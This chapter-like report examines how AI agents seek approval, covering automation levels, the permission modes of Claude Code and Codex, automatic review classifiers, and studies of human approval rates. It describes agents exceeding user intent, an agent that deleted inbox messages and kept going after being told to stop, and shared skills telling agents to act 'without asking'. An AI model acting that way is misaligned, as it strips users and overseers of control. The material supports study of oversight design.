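The air traffic assistant that Veyrié and colleagues designed can take only a few kinds of action, which they chose in advance. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as files, commands, browsers or accounts, as well as writing text. It takes instructions in ordinary language and usually has a much wider choice of completions. A completion is whatever an AI system returns or does in response to an instruction. Carrying out the whole instruction and refusing it are only two of the possible completions.

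### Ten responses to one instruction

Suppose the membership secretary of a sailing club tells an agent to "delete the inactive accounts from our members' database". Nobody has logged in to 1,400 of the club's 6,000 accounts for a year, but 90 of those 1,400 belong to members who still pay their subscriptions. The other 1,310 have neither a login nor a payment. The table places ten ways the agent could handle the request on the scale of 2000.

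| Level | What the agent does | Whose approval it seeks | What the secretary can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Nobody's | Everything |
| 2 | Lists every definition of "inactive" that the data allow, with the number of accounts each covers | The secretary's, through the choice of a definition | Everything |
| 3 | Offers the three most sensible definitions | The same | Everything |
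| 4 | Recommends "no login and no payment for a year" and writes the command for the secretary to run | The secretary's, through running the command | Everything until the command runs |
| 5 | Prepares the deletion, shows the 1,310 names and waits for a yes | The secretary's | Everything until the yes |
| 6 | Announces that it will delete the 1,310 accounts at 5 p.m. unless the secretary objects | Nobody's, but an objection stops it | Everything until 5 p.m. |
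| 7 | Deletes the accounts, then reports how many and by what definition | Nobody's | Only what a backup allows |
| 8 | Deletes them and gives details on request | Nobody's | The same, if the secretary asks |
| 9 | Deletes them and reports only if its own assessment rates the matter as worth a message | Nobody's | The same, if a message arrives |
| 10 | Deletes them and accepts no further instructions on the matter | Nobody's | Nothing through the agent |

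A refusal can be more helpful than level 1 suggests. The agent might decline because the club has to keep payment records, and offer to remove old contact details instead. The scale does not cover reasons or counter-proposals, because it assumes that the person and the computer already agree on the kind of action. It also has no level for a clarifying question, such as what the secretary means by "inactive", though a list of three definitions would nearly fit one.

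In the airliner example, the computer generated the new route. Here the secretary asked for a deletion, so the agent has some consent before it starts, but the request doesn't specify which accounts to delete. Approval at level 5 is useful because the secretary sees all 1,310 names and may have had only 200 in mind. If the secretary had supplied a list of account numbers, asking for confirmation would do little more than catch typing errors.

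From level 4 upwards, the secretary can recover deleted accounts only from a backup, whether or not anybody approved the deletion. An agent that makes a backup and then works at level 7 may therefore leave the club safer than one that asks for approval but makes no backup.

The agent can also handle parts of the job at different levels of automation. It could deactivate the 1,310 accounts immediately and report that it had done so, because one command would reactivate them. It could wait for approval before deleting them permanently, and ask separately about the 90 paying members. The secretary would get most of the benefit right away and would have to think hard about only 90 accounts.

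### Whose approval counts

A secretary may be allowed to use a database but not to delete records from it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties to an agent's action in five layers. The top layer is the human users and the people whose data are involved. Below them are the operator (the organisation that sets up the agent and its policies), the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents it delegates to, and the tools that carry out the actions.

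Authority should not grow as it passes down these layers. The secretary cannot authorise a deletion that the club, as operator, prohibits, and the agent cannot give a sub-agent more power than it received. If the main agent approves a sub-agent's request to delete, no person has consented. Surapani and colleagues want the system to check authority each time an agent calls a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential that the agent received at the start. For the club, this would mean checking whether this secretary may delete these accounts for this purpose, as well as whether the agent has the database password.

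### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their levels on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and separate it from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that runs sums in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

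They worked through one request at all five levels, asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The last column's comparison with the earlier scale is approximate.

| Level and user's role | Who does the work | What the user controls | Nearest levels on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | The user plans; the agent suggests searches or summarises on request | The whole workflow | 2 to 5 |
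| L2 Collaborator | Both plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Can edit the plan and take over any task | No single level |
| L3 Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for preferences and expertise | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | No single level |
| L4 Approver | The agent, which turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off | Answers those requests | 5 for the sign-offs, 7 or above for the rest |
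| L5 Observer | The agent | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | 7 to 9 |

At L3, where the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report before writing it. At L4, where the user is an approver, the agent has already picked a bullet-pointed summary and asks the user only to confirm. The L4 user has less to do but is also less likely to mention a need that the agent hasn't thought of.

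Approval is near the top of this scale but in the middle of the 1978 one, because Feng and colleagues' levels apply to a whole task instead of one decision. An L4 agent makes most decisions without asking. In their example, the user specifies beforehand which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The membership secretary could require approval for permanent deletion and let the agent choose the backup format.

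None of the five levels includes a veto window. The L5 user can shut the agent down but cannot cancel one action and let the rest continue, so someone who objects to deleting the 90 paying members would have to stop the whole job. Feng and colleagues think L5 agents may carry more risk than benefit in most cases, but could be useful where a user's involvement would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

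The Defense Science Board's objection to giving a whole vehicle one label applies here too, since an L4 agent that asks before deletions is very different from one that asks only for passwords. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Evaluators would run the agent without a user, then add user involvement step by step until it performed well enough. This test partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability, because an incompetent agent designed to act alone would fail without a user and receive a low level.

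### Approval for each action

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. As of late November 2026, Anthropic documents six permission modes. Manual mode is management by consent at level 5. The agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and shows a permission prompt, where the user can allow that specific action.

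If the secretary used Claude Code in this mode, a prompt would show the deletion command before it ran. If the command selected accounts by login date alone, it would include the 90 paying members, but the prompt would show the date and not their names. The secretary could approve an accurate description of the action and still miss its effect, as Olson's pilots did when they approved a runway change without knowing that it deleted their altitude limits.

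Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, asks for approval mainly when it needs to leave its sandbox, a boundary the operating system enforces on what the agent can change or reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, the usual setting let Codex edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking, but required approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

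The sandbox makes approval depend on where an action takes place. Codex could need approval to fetch a harmless web page but not to rewrite a file in the folder. To account for this, OpenAI recommended the setting only for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and read-only access elsewhere. Codex also always asked before calling an outside tool that the tool's developer had marked as destructive. This protects the club's database only if the developer applied the label.

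Switching off approval prompts can either block an AI system's actions or let it carry them out without asking. According to OpenAI, Codex does not stop for approval under its "never" policy. With read-only access it then cannot make changes, while with full access it can change anything. Claude Code has a mode for each case. One refuses every action that would have needed a prompt, which suits automated jobs with no user present, and another carries out nearly all of them.

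### Approval of a plan

A user can also approve a plan for the whole job. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the project until the user accepts the plan. Before accepting it, the user can rewrite it in a text editor or send it back with comments.

Accepting the plan also sets the level of automation for the work that follows. Anthropic offers one option that approves the plan and has an automatic check review the actions, and another that approves the plan but still asks the user to approve each edit. Similarly, a pilot who accepts a route of twelve turns can let the automation fly it or confirm each turn.

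For the club, a plan might be to back up the database, select accounts with no login or payment for a year, deactivate them, and delete them after a month. The secretary could spot a missing backup or a bad definition of an inactive account more easily in this plan than in a series of commands, since a single command rarely shows what has been left out. Users seem to treat plans differently from single prompts, rejecting plans far more often, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

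But the secretary approves the plan before anyone has counted the accounts. If the secretary expects 200 and the agent finds 1,310, the approval covers the method but arguably not the result. A plan should therefore state when the agent must ask for approval again, for example if it finds more than 300 accounts.

An agent may show the user a plan without asking for a response. In Feng and colleagues' example, an L3 agent waits for comments on its plan, while an L4 agent displays the plan for information and starts work. The user needs to know which is happening, or they may think the agent won't start until they reply.

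### Permission in advance

Claude Code lets programmers write rules that allow particular commands, deny them or require approval each time, so they don't have to keep approving the same kind of action. A programmer might allow the project's tests, require approval before any change goes to a shared server, and deny access to a folder of passwords. Denials apply in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all approval prompts.

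An allow rule is consent to actions that nobody has proposed yet, so its breadth matters. A rule that allows one test command is easy to judge, but one that allows any Python program covers almost anything a computer can do, including deleting the club's records. Anthropic suspends such broad rules while its automatic check is in use and restores them afterwards. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026, advised users to allow narrow commands, because broad rules often remove the boundary that the reviewer is meant to guard.

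Users also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. Claude Code's automatic check treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that would break it, and the agent cannot lift the limit by concluding that the user's condition has been met. But the limit exists only as text in the conversation, and can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

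To override a block by giving permission in conversation, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "Delete the inactive accounts" names the action but doesn't specify which accounts, so it may well not be enough. The permission normally covers one action.

### Instructions not to ask

Agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions for a type of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. Programmers share and copy skills widely, so some of an agent's standing instructions come from people its user has never met. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English skills from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for lines that reduce human control over the agent.

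The researchers searched the skills for 36 wording patterns, such as "without asking", and labelled 2,097 of the matching lines by hand. They then trained a program to classify the other matches, about 1.37 million in all. About 5.8% of the skills contained a line that loosened oversight, and 16.9% contained one that tightened it, for example by requiring approval before a release.

The loosening lines most often told the agent to run commands with an option that suppresses prompts (33.9%), to skip confirmation (27.4%) or to keep going without stopping (16.0%). A few stated that starting the skill counted as approval of everything in it. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of loosening lines applied unconditionally. A line that suppresses prompts only during automated tests, when nobody is present to answer them, is much easier to defend than one that applies everywhere.

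Sanko and Tian think most of these authors wanted convenience and meant no harm. Waiting for a person is tedious when a job installs twenty packages. But the author who wrote "proceed without asking" did not know that somebody would load the skill on a computer connected to a membership database. That line can determine whether the agent's user or operator sees a request, even though the skill's author is neither.

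Skills that ran system commands, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, after adjusting for how much each skill covered oversight. Loosening lines were therefore more common where an agent could do more damage. Skills that recorded or published code changes were an exception, with twice the odds of containing a tightening line.

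The study measured text, not behaviour, so it does not show how often agents obeyed these lines. The counts are also rough. The trained program found 61% of the loosening lines in a test sample, and 70% of the lines it flagged were loosening lines. Sanko and Tian estimate that the 36 patterns matched only about a third of the loosening lines, so the true share of skills with such lines is probably higher than one in seventeen.

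A few widely copied skills cause much of the spread. Half of the occurrences came from 1.1% of the distinct loosening lines, so a small number of authors could fix many copies by adding a condition. Users also have some protection because the agent's software enforces some checkpoints. Other checkpoints exist only as instructions, and a line in a skill can cancel them.

### Automatic checks before the user

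Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 2026, after tests in which it blocked dangerous commands more often than people did. By late November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

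The system checks each action in a fixed order, starting with the user's own rules. Most file reads, and most edits in the working folder, then go ahead without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, sending sensitive data elsewhere, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action for another attempt.

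After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. This is adaptive automation triggered by repeated blocks. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. If nobody is present, as in a scheduled overnight job, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the job.

OpenAI's Auto-review uses a separate reviewer agent to answer requests to cross the sandbox boundary, which would otherwise go to the user. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent's training favours completing the task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a particular action should run. In the version OpenAI documented in May and June 2026, the reviewer could allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, needed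 sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and refused critical ones.

Each refusal came with an instruction for the main agent to find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex ended its current turn. In a long session where the reviewer refuses every sixth request, Codex never reaches ten refusals in 50 reviews and continues, while Claude Code reaches its limit of twenty total refusals after 120 reviews and returns to the user. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer of 2026, so its numbers may have changed.

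Both products block an action if the automatic reviewer fails to give a verdict, so they treat a machine's silence as a refusal, as management by consent does with a person's. For the user, however, an action that the classifier allows is at about level 7, because it happens without a request for approval and the user can read about it afterwards. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the "user" who approves can be another AI system, whereas the older definition of management by consent requires a person.

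When the prompts return, a user who has been away for an hour first has to work out what the agent was doing. The blocked actions may not be dangerous. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. It also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include the club's database.

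### Matching approval to risk and reversibility

Blocking irreversible actions while letting routine edits through is one way to choose which actions need a person's approval. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot approve every step as agents carry out longer chains of actions. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help.

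Singapore's framework for agents lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Permanently deleting 1,310 accounts is irreversible and probably high-stakes, but deactivating them is neither.

The principle also affects what an approver can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an Amazon service that can return a proposed action to the person so they can change its details, and a framework from the software company LangChain that offers approve, edit and reject. Olson's pilots were under pressure to accept proposals because refusing one meant minutes of reprogramming, and an edit option removes some of that pressure. With an edit option, the secretary could take the 90 paying members off the list and approve the rest.

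Bengio and colleagues also endorse graduated autonomy, or relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable, but reliability is harder to prove for harmful actions than this suggests. In the warehouse calculation, acting without approval was better, even if waiting did no harm, once the error rate fell below B/(H + B). If a wrong deletion does 10,000 times as much harm (H) as a right one does good (B), that rate is about one in 10,000. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an operator would need about 30,000 deletions without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low. Keeping deleted accounts recoverable for a month would reduce the harm of a wrong deletion immediately.

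People from AI companies, universities and governments contributed to the report, which draws on the companies' published practices. It is good evidence of what developers and researchers agree on, but it does not test whether the recommended checkpoints catch mistakes.

The report goes further on reversal than the products' approval rules do. It recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that whoever controls the agent's environment be responsible for undoing its effects. Google Cloud has called for software that groups related actions so that people can reverse them together. At the club, restoring the accounts would not help much if the agent had also deleted the members' boat bookings in a separate step. If it had written to 1,310 people to tell them that their membership was over, the club could not undo the letters by restoring a backup.

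## How people use approval and veto with AI agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. When Anthropic later made automatic checks the default in Claude Code, in August 2026, it put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic took the high rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone cannot show it, because most requests are harmless. If three requests in a hundred deserved a refusal, a user who read every one carefully would also approve 97%. Judging users' attention would require knowing how many of the bad requests they approved.

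Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they are willing to say no. But programmers usually have opinions about how to do a job and may reject a plan only to change one step, while a request to run a routine test gives them little to disagree with. The difference between 39% for plans and 3% for single prompts could mean that people ignore single prompts, or that plans need changing more often.

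### Turning the prompts off

Many users no longer approved each action. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips nearly all prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python.

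Tedium seems to be a large part of the reason. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that answering requests defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that its customer Gusto adopted the automatic check because engineers tired of prompts were moving towards bypassing permissions entirely.

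Approval gives no protection in a session where the user has turned it off, so a designer who adds prompts to make an agent safer has to account for users who will respond by disabling them all.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

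The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that they stopped.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so having a person review whatever the check allows might add little.

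Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Getting used to approving seems the most likely explanation. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random points, so the drop could also be partly due to hasty testers getting through more prompts and making up more of the later group.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code, built the automatic check, and published the study in the announcement that made the check the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because the code was not theirs and they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Some may have assumed that they could not do any damage in a paid study. People guarding their own work would probably catch more than 13.6% of such commands.

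The test was also easier than real work because every session included an obviously dangerous command. In real work, a bad request may look reasonable and appear only after months of good ones.

A high catch rate can also come from refusing too much, since a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers or the check refused in this study. In its earlier post, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, which suggests that its catch rate does not come from blocking nearly everything.

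The experiment compared human approvers with a machine approver. No group had a veto, so the experiment did not test whether the same people would have noticed more or less if the agent had announced each command and given them 30 seconds to object.

In the warehouse example, much of the advantage of consent came from unanswered proposals, because those orders did not go ahead. A manager who approves by reflex answers every proposal, so consent loses that protection. Under the warehouse formula, consent is then better than veto for perishable goods only if approvers catch over 5 percentage points more of the bad orders than veto holders do. If approvers catch bad orders at the 13.6% rate, veto holders would have to catch less than 8.6%. At the 5% catch rate of long sessions, consent would at best match veto, and only if veto holders caught nothing.

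### What the automatic check misses

In an earlier post, Anthropic described testing the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. The check would have allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing that it could overwrite the project's shared history.

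An automatic approver has to decide how far the user's words extend, whereas a person who reads the request knows what they meant.

The sample is too small to give a precise rate. It also includes actions that an employee had refused, so any comparison with the machine is biased in people's favour. Anthropic has since changed the check, and the two tests used different commands, so the difference between the 17% and the 11% it missed in the tester study does not show how much the check has improved.

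In its earlier post, Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve each action carefully. It also warned against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated that advice in August. The advice is sound only if those reviews are careful, and an operator who has already approved 50 routine commands that day may not carefully review the one that alters a live database.

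### Sessions that a safety system had flagged

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and all had been flagged for review by its safety systems. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious at 7 or above, and deleting rows from a live database would be a 7. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

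This is closer to real work than the tester study, but the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of automatic ones, then 100,000 sessions of each type would include 1,000 flagged manual sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and 4,000 flagged automatic sessions, 96 of them seriously harmful. Manual approval would then have the lower overall rate of harm.

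Users also chose their mode or kept the default, and they may have done different work in each mode. The comparison is consistent with automatic checks preventing harm, but the tester study is better evidence because people and the machine judged the same commands.

Researchers outside the company have criticised both user approvals and automatic decisions. According to Salerno and colleagues, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automatic decisions that were hard to inspect or control. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

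### Requests in plain language

In Yan's experiment, 113 people who do not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering e-mail, an airport trip and the evening afterwards. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Every request described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

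One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. In a third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Participants | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
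| The person, for every action | 34 | 18 | 60% |
| A model first, then the person | 44 | 10 | 54% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants for approval, so the 54% in the second row also measures people's judgement. They had only ten requests to consider, yet they approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Cutting the number of prompts did not make people stricter, at least over such a short session.

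Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan could not determine why this group was more lenient than the others. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already taken precautions.

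Yan added people to the third group after random assignment ended, but the original participants showed much the same pattern. The difference between the first and third groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the second and third did not. Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to tell which design protects them better.

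Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. The third group provides stronger evidence of lapses. Its participants approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, though some may have changed their minds when they saw the details.

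The 60% catch rate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, read descriptions instead of commands, and met a questionable action every two or three requests. Any of these three differences could explain much of the gap, and the two studies also counted different things as bad. Plain descriptions are the easiest of the three to copy in a product.

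Yan suggests a veto for reversible actions, in which the user could cancel during a short countdown or undo the action afterwards. Yan did not test this design.

### What programmers say they do

In a 2026 survey of programmers by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges.

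In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible, so these figures are not error rates.

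Among developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Code review happens after the work, and the reviewer can reread the text. An approval prompt interrupts the work, and the user has to predict an effect that may never appear in the code, such as the deletion of a file elsewhere on the computer.

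Developers who knew about the risks did not review more closely either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users of several agents may both hear more stories and face more prompts, and the survey's measures may not have fully captured that. But the result gives little reason to think that warning approvers about past incidents is enough to make them read what they approve.

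Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous action types without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the approver something concrete to check, and propose that agents also preview the effects of other actions. For the sailing club, that would mean showing the 1,310 names instead of the deletion command. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for later experiments.

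Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two-thirds of the social media and referral responses that had passed their first checks, mostly because people had finished too quickly. People probably overstate how careful they are, so careless approval may be more common than they report.

### Plans and checkpoints

Users readily reject plans, which suggests that approval works better when it covers a decision they have views on. But a plan is useful as a safeguard only if the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Developers who assume this have little reason to check individual actions and might not notice when the agent departs from the plan.

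One remedy is for the agent to ask for confirmation again partway through the task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. But the option people prefer may not protect them, as with the pilots who preferred management by consent and still missed conflicts.

About 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked, 59% wanted it to check in when it left the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

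A refusal can be as ambiguous as an approval. If the secretary refuses a command that deletes 1,310 accounts, she may object only to that command or to deleting accounts at all. An agent that assumes she objects only to the command may look for another way to delete the accounts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

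### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to replace approval with something closer to management by exception. Blockchain News, summarising an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a message).

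In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent. It also suggests that, because the product started out asking for approval, some people may only have been switching to the setting they had wanted from the beginning. People who complete 750 sessions also probably differ from those who stop after ten.

It is unclear how much the extra interruptions add to oversight. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic reports that its employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may mean that the agent needed less correction, or that people were watching less. As with approvals, assessing oversight would require comparing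 the number of interventions with the number of harmful actions that nobody stopped.

People interrupt AI agents mostly to redirect them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent and stepped in when necessary. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

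The low figure may mean that risky commands are rare, or that they are hard to catch in time. Interrupting works better for mistakes that build up slowly. An agent that misunderstands a task may work in the wrong direction for ten minutes, which gives the user time to notice, but a deletion may be over in a second.

An interruption also has to stop the agent. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. Her approval rule and her order to stop were both only messages to the agent, which it could ignore. A stop control that shuts down the program works even if the agent ignores messages.

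Developers who give agents more freedom do not seem to compensate with other precautions. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers granted in 11 kinds of work with their use of safeguards, such as limits on the agent's access, and found no significant link in any of 110 comparisons. Where developers granted more autonomy, they also approved more often without close review. A user who moves from approving an agent's actions to interrupting them may therefore have only their own attention to rely on.

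### Whether supervising agents wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities it depends on. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It extends Bainbridge's argument about operators' fading skills from process plants to AI agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each action, following a long stream of commands and reasoning, and foreseeing side effects. Tired people fall back on shortcuts, such as accepting an explanation because it is fluent.

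Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a danger that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may treat people's approvals as a signal of success when they train the next version of an agent. If weary users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident, simplified summaries, and users would then approve actions even more carelessly. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this loop as a possibility and cite no case where the whole cycle has been measured. Some of their evidence that skills decline comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it applies only indirectly to people who approve actions.

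Wu and colleagues' survey fits part of the argument. Although 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to admit this. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot establish that the strain caused these approvals or that anyone's skill had declined.

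Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people will not necessarily adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. They also doubt that better displays would be enough, since an explanation can be wrong and a tired user may not read it.

Proposed changes affect both the software and the job. An agent could ask for the user's view before showing its recommendation, which might preserve some of the memory benefit of producing an answer oneself. It could also group related actions into one review. Employers could rotate people between supervising agents and working unassisted, or assign approval to someone who does not benefit from approving quickly.

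Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Doing this regularly would give an employer the catch rates for its own staff and kind of work, which the warehouse formula requires. Frequent planted errors would also give supervisors practice in spotting faults. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to assess people's performance.

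Most of these measures slow the user down, and the paper cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Users already avoid delay in a quarter of Claude Code's sessions by starting them with the prompts switched off. A company can set the permission mode for all its employees, but a programmer working alone can remove the extra steps by changing a setting.
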